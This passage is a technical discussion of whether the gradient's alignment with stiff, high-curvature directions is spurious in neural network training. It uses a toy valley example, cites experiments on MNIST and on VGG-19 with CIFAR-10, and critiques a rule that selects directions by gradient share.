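Song and colleagues call the alignment spurious because the stiff part of the gradient makes up most of each update but does not help lower the loss. Deng and colleagues, including Song, call it "suspicious" instead. *DOME* (2025) treats the stiff subspace as a "nuisance subspace" that an optimiser can filter out.

"Spurious" describes the inference from alignment to progress better than it describes the stiff directions themselves, because the network has to learn those directions first. In the valley example, a run from (1, 1) starts with a loss of 500.5, of which 500 comes from x. Full-batch descent with η = 0.0001 brings the stiff part below 0.5 in 33 steps, but takes over 10,000 to remove most of the flat part. During those first steps, alignment correctly shows where the loss is falling. Later, noise can keep the alignment at nearly the same value even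 when movement along x no longer produces net progress. Similarly, when Zakarin and Singh updated an MNIST network only along its stiff directions, its loss kept falling until about step 50.

The stiff directions still affect training after movement along them stops lowering the loss. They limit the step size, and movement along them holds down the sharpness, so removing them from the updates can make later training unstable. They may also affect generalisation. When Wang and Roberts raised the step size from 0.1 to 3.2 in full-batch training of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy rose from 67.1% to 73.6%. They attribute the gain to instability along stiff directions, but larger steps also change movement through the bulk, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

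AliAhmad and Shukla choose directions by their share of the gradient, which has the same problem. At (0.01, 0.5), their rule with a threshold of 0.95 would keep only x and discard y, which accounts for most of the remaining loss. Dividing each squared gradient component by the curvature in that direction would rank y first. In a network, though, this ranking becomes unreliable for the flattest directions, where the curvature is close to zero or negative.
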